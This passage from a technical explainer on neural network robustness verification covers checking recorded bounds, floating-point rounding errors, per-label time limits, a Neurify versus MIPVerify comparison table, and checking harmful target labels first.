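An attack on all the wrong labels can catch a label that was dismissed by mistake, as long as the attack ignores the screening results. If it finds an adversarial example for a dismissed label, the bounds must be wrong. This would work in the example with d, but the planted counterexamples show that adversarial examples can be hard to find. On two of the networks, Zhou, Shen and colleagues measured how far the planted points lay from the nearest correctly labelled input. The average distances were about 0.0003 and 0.0007, in boxes with radii of 0.5 and 0.2 respectively.

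ACT checks the bounds by running sampled inputs through the network and comparing the results with the computed ranges. If a hidden unit has an upper bound of 3 and reaches 3.2 on a sampled input, the bound is false. This check can reveal an error even when none of the samples is an adversarial example, so it might well have exposed the pooling mistake. But passing it doesn't prove that the bounds are right.

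Recording the bounds allows a stronger check. For each dismissed label, a verifier can save the range of every hidden unit, the two lines around every unstable ReLU and the final linear function below the margin. A separate program can then confirm that

- each range follows from the ranges and lines of the earlier layers,
- the two lines enclose the ReLU over the whole of its range, and
- the final function follows from the lines and has a positive minimum over the box.

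Checking bounds takes much less time than finding good ones, because the slopes are already fixed. α-CROWN may need 100 rounds to choose the slopes, while the checker needs only one pass. The checker should read the network file with its own code, since a checker built on auto_LiRPA would have repeated the pooling error.

Some complete verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check. According to Zhou, Shen and colleagues, these methods work only with a particular verifier, so they can't test most other tools. A proof checker also needs the full list of wrong labels to detect that one is missing.

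### Rounding errors

Even a correct program can dismiss a reachable label if it ignores rounding. The 32-bit format that many networks use has 24 binary digits of precision, so it can't represent 16,777,217, and a computer rounds this number to 16,777,216. Suppose the margin of a target label is

−16,777,216 − 1 + 16,777,216 + 0.5.

The exact result is −0.5, so the target label has the higher score. A computer that adds the terms from left to right loses the 1 to rounding and gets +0.5, while one that cancels the two large numbers first gets −0.5. Real scores and their rounding errors are much smaller, but the order of the additions can still change the sign of a margin close to zero.

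The order of arithmetic operations matters because the verifier and the deployed network may run on different hardware. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that sound verifiers bound the full-precision model, which is the wrong model to check when the deployed network rounds its results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) adds that common file formats for networks hide number types and numerical optimisations. It therefore tests whether general software verifiers can analyse the code that runs the network. Earlier attempts to do this had mixed results.

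A verifier can account for rounding error in its own calculation by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. To cover a deployed network, the verifier must also allow for differences between its model and that network. If the margins of the two can differ by up to 10⁻⁴, a lower bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ is too small to dismiss a label. Passing the label to the back end doesn't help unless the back end also requires a margin above 10⁻⁴.

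The 2026 competition settled borderline cases by running every counterexample on a fixed version of one program, ONNX Runtime. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but can't give a verdict that holds for every implementation.

Rounding can also produce false counterexamples. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the verifier Venus returned some images that were not adversarial. Among the ten they print, the network still recognises the altered 3, 5 and 7 correctly. Running the network on the returned image catches this. When a counterexample is false, the procedure must mark the label as undecided, because the label has not been shown to be safe.

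### Labels that run out of time

The labels of an image often share one time limit, and a hard label early in the list can use it all up. Suppose the limit is 100 seconds. Label A is safe, but proving this would take 500 seconds, while label B has an adversarial example that the verifier can find in 5. If A comes first, the run ends with "unknown" and the verifier never checks B. Sorting by affinity can cause this, because slow labels may rank high.

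Limiting the time per label avoids the problem. A verifier could spend up to 1 second on each label, then 2 seconds on each unsettled label, then 4, and so on. Even if it restarts its search each round, it finds B's adversarial example after 27 seconds, 15 on A and 12 on B. A verifier that can pause and resume its search would need less time. With many labels, the first rounds have to be very short. The competition's TinyImageNet problems have 199 wrong labels and a limit of 100 seconds, which leaves about half a second per label if a tool handles them one at a time.

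Limits also explain why guidance changed some of Neurify's answers. The table compares how many images Neurify proved robust on Wan and colleagues' smallest network with the exact number from MIPVerify.

| ε | Neurify alone | Guided Neurify | MIPVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 3 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| 5 | 78 | 79 | 85 |
| 7 | 44 | 49 | 53 |
| 9 | 25 | 30 | 37 |
| 11 | 8 | 10 | 19 |

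Across all three networks, guidance raised the number of images proved robust in nine of the 18 runs and lowered it in two. The guided version never proved more images robust than MIPVerify did, so there's no sign that the extra proofs are false.

Wan and colleagues credit the extra proofs to sorting the labels, which they say makes Neurify less likely to reach its cap on refinements. Sorting can't be the whole explanation, because on a robust image every remaining label needs a proof, whatever the order. Checking each label in a separate call may matter more. Suppose the cap is 100 refinements and three labels need 40 each. A single call for all three would need 120, so it returns "unknown", while three separate calls stay under the cap if each one starts counting from zero.

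The two lower counts have a different cause. Neurify doesn't check whether the network classifies the original image correctly, so it counts a misclassified image as robust if the predicted label stays the same. On the network with two layers of 100 units, it reported 100 robust images at ε = 1, including two that were misclassified. The guided version reported 98 because it excludes misclassified images.

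These differences matter when researchers use proof counts to compare networks. At ε = 7, the same network scores 44 per cent with one version of Neurify and 49 per cent with the other. Reporting undecided images separately, as in the MIPVerify paper, shows how much of a gap in scores could come from the verifier.

### Violations after the first

Stopping at the first adversarial example is enough to refute robustness, but it leaves the remaining labels unexamined. Take Guo and colleagues' image of a 7 at ε = 5, for which label 3 comes first on the list. If the verifier finds an adversarial example for 3, it can report the following:

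| Target labels | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4, 5, 6, 8 | Safe | Score bounds |
| 3 | Reachable | Adversarial image |
| 9, 2 | Not examined | None |

A plain "not robust" result leaves out most of this. The proofs that rule out six of the labels are still valid, so a user who worries only about a 7 being mistaken for a 1 already has the proof they need. It is still unknown whether the 7 could be mistaken for a 9.

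The difference is more serious in Guo and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, where mistaking a dog for a cat is acceptable but mistaking it for a car is dangerous. "Cat" will often come first on the list because its score is likely to be closer to the score for "dog". If "cat" is reachable, the run ends without checking "car", so the user doesn't learn whether the dangerous mistake is possible.

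Counting the reported labels over many images doesn't solve this. Suppose both "cat" and "car" are reachable on 30 images, and "cat" is always checked first. The results will then list 30 confusions with cats and none with cars, only because of the order of the checks. Two networks with the same adversarial accuracy can also differ greatly in the harm their mistakes would cause.

When some mistakes matter more than others, the verifier should check the harmful labels first, even if they are unlikely to be reachable, and should finish checking them even after it finds a violation for a harmless label. If two of nine wrong labels are harmful, this adds at most two checks to a run that would otherwise have stopped early. Reporting on all nine labels takes no extra time on a robust image, but it takes longer on a non-robust one because the verifier can't stop at the first violation.

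In *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, Li, Ji and colleagues use "asymmetric robustness" to refer to perturbations that can be larger in one direction than the other, not to unequal treatment of labels. In their example, a classifier of numbers between 0 and 1 changes its answer just above 0.5. Around an input of 0.3, the largest symmetric safe range is 0.1 to 0.5, while an asymmetric one extends from 0 to 0.5.

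The two ideas could work together if each target label had its own safe range. In the earlier example with d, the range for the runner-up is the whole interval from −1 to 1, while the range for the third label ends just below 0.8. If only the third label is harmful, a monitor could allow any negative d but reject values of 0.8 or more.
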